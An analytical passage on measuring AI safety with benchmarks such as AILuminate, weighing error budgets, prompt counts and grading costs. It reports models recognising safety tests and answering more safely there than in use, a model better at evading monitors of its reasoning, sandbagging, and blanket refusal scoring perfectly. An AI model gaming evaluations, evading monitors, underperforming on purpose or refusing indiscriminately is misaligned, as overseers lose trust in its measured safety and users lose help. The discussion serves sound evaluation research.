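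An operator could test whether a model is safer than its capability predicts. Suppose that, across existing models, each 10-point rise on a capability index goes with a 1.5-point rise in the safety score. A new model that scores 12 points higher on capability and 2 points higher on safety has gained only 0.2 points beyond the prediction. With the earlier disagreement rate of 20%, detecting 0.2 points in a separate test would take about 428,000 items, even if the prediction were exact. Users also may not care whether a safety gain comes from greater capability, since a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests because it understands them better still protects people.

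Weak models can also look safe. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A chatbot that refused everything would also get a perfect score on AILuminate, which counts only unsafe responses. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and can ban those who break its rules. More broadly, Stanford HAI reports that training methods aimed at one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made models worse at others.

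Test recognition is a more serious threat, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it than in use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, can recognise an evaluation. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a similar statement from OpenAI about its newer models.

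OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The workplace scores alone therefore can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real offices.

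A larger error budget would not help. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of dangerous requests in real use, but always answers safely when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test prompts, its measured rate is 1.0%. Its successor is equally unsafe in real use but recognises 90% of the prompts, so its measured rate is 0.2%. The successor will pass any well-run test of improvement, and even a million new prompts of the same kind would only confirm the result more precisely. The gain counts as real under the definition used for benchmarks, because the population score has improved.

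Items taken from real use would be harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Such traffic would also be a natural population to sample from, much like a patient register. But the company under test owns the traffic, so an independent operator would have to persuade it to share. Item response theory may offer an outside operator some help, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to detect naive sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

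Defenders of error budgets can accept all these limits and still argue that error control is necessary, though not sufficient. If a fall from 1.0% to 0.2% might be luck, there is no point in asking whether capability or test recognition caused it. The experiments that could answer that question also need error control. For example, a tester might rewrite each prompt to look like ordinary traffic and compare a model's answers to the two versions. Repeating that comparison for every new model on the same hidden prompts would create the same reuse problem.

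The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that new prompts are the best use of the money. On AILuminate, grading mistakes are thought to cause more error than the random selection of prompts. There, $10,000 would buy either about 800 more prompts or three human judgments on each of about 3,300 responses, and the human judgments would probably improve the results more.
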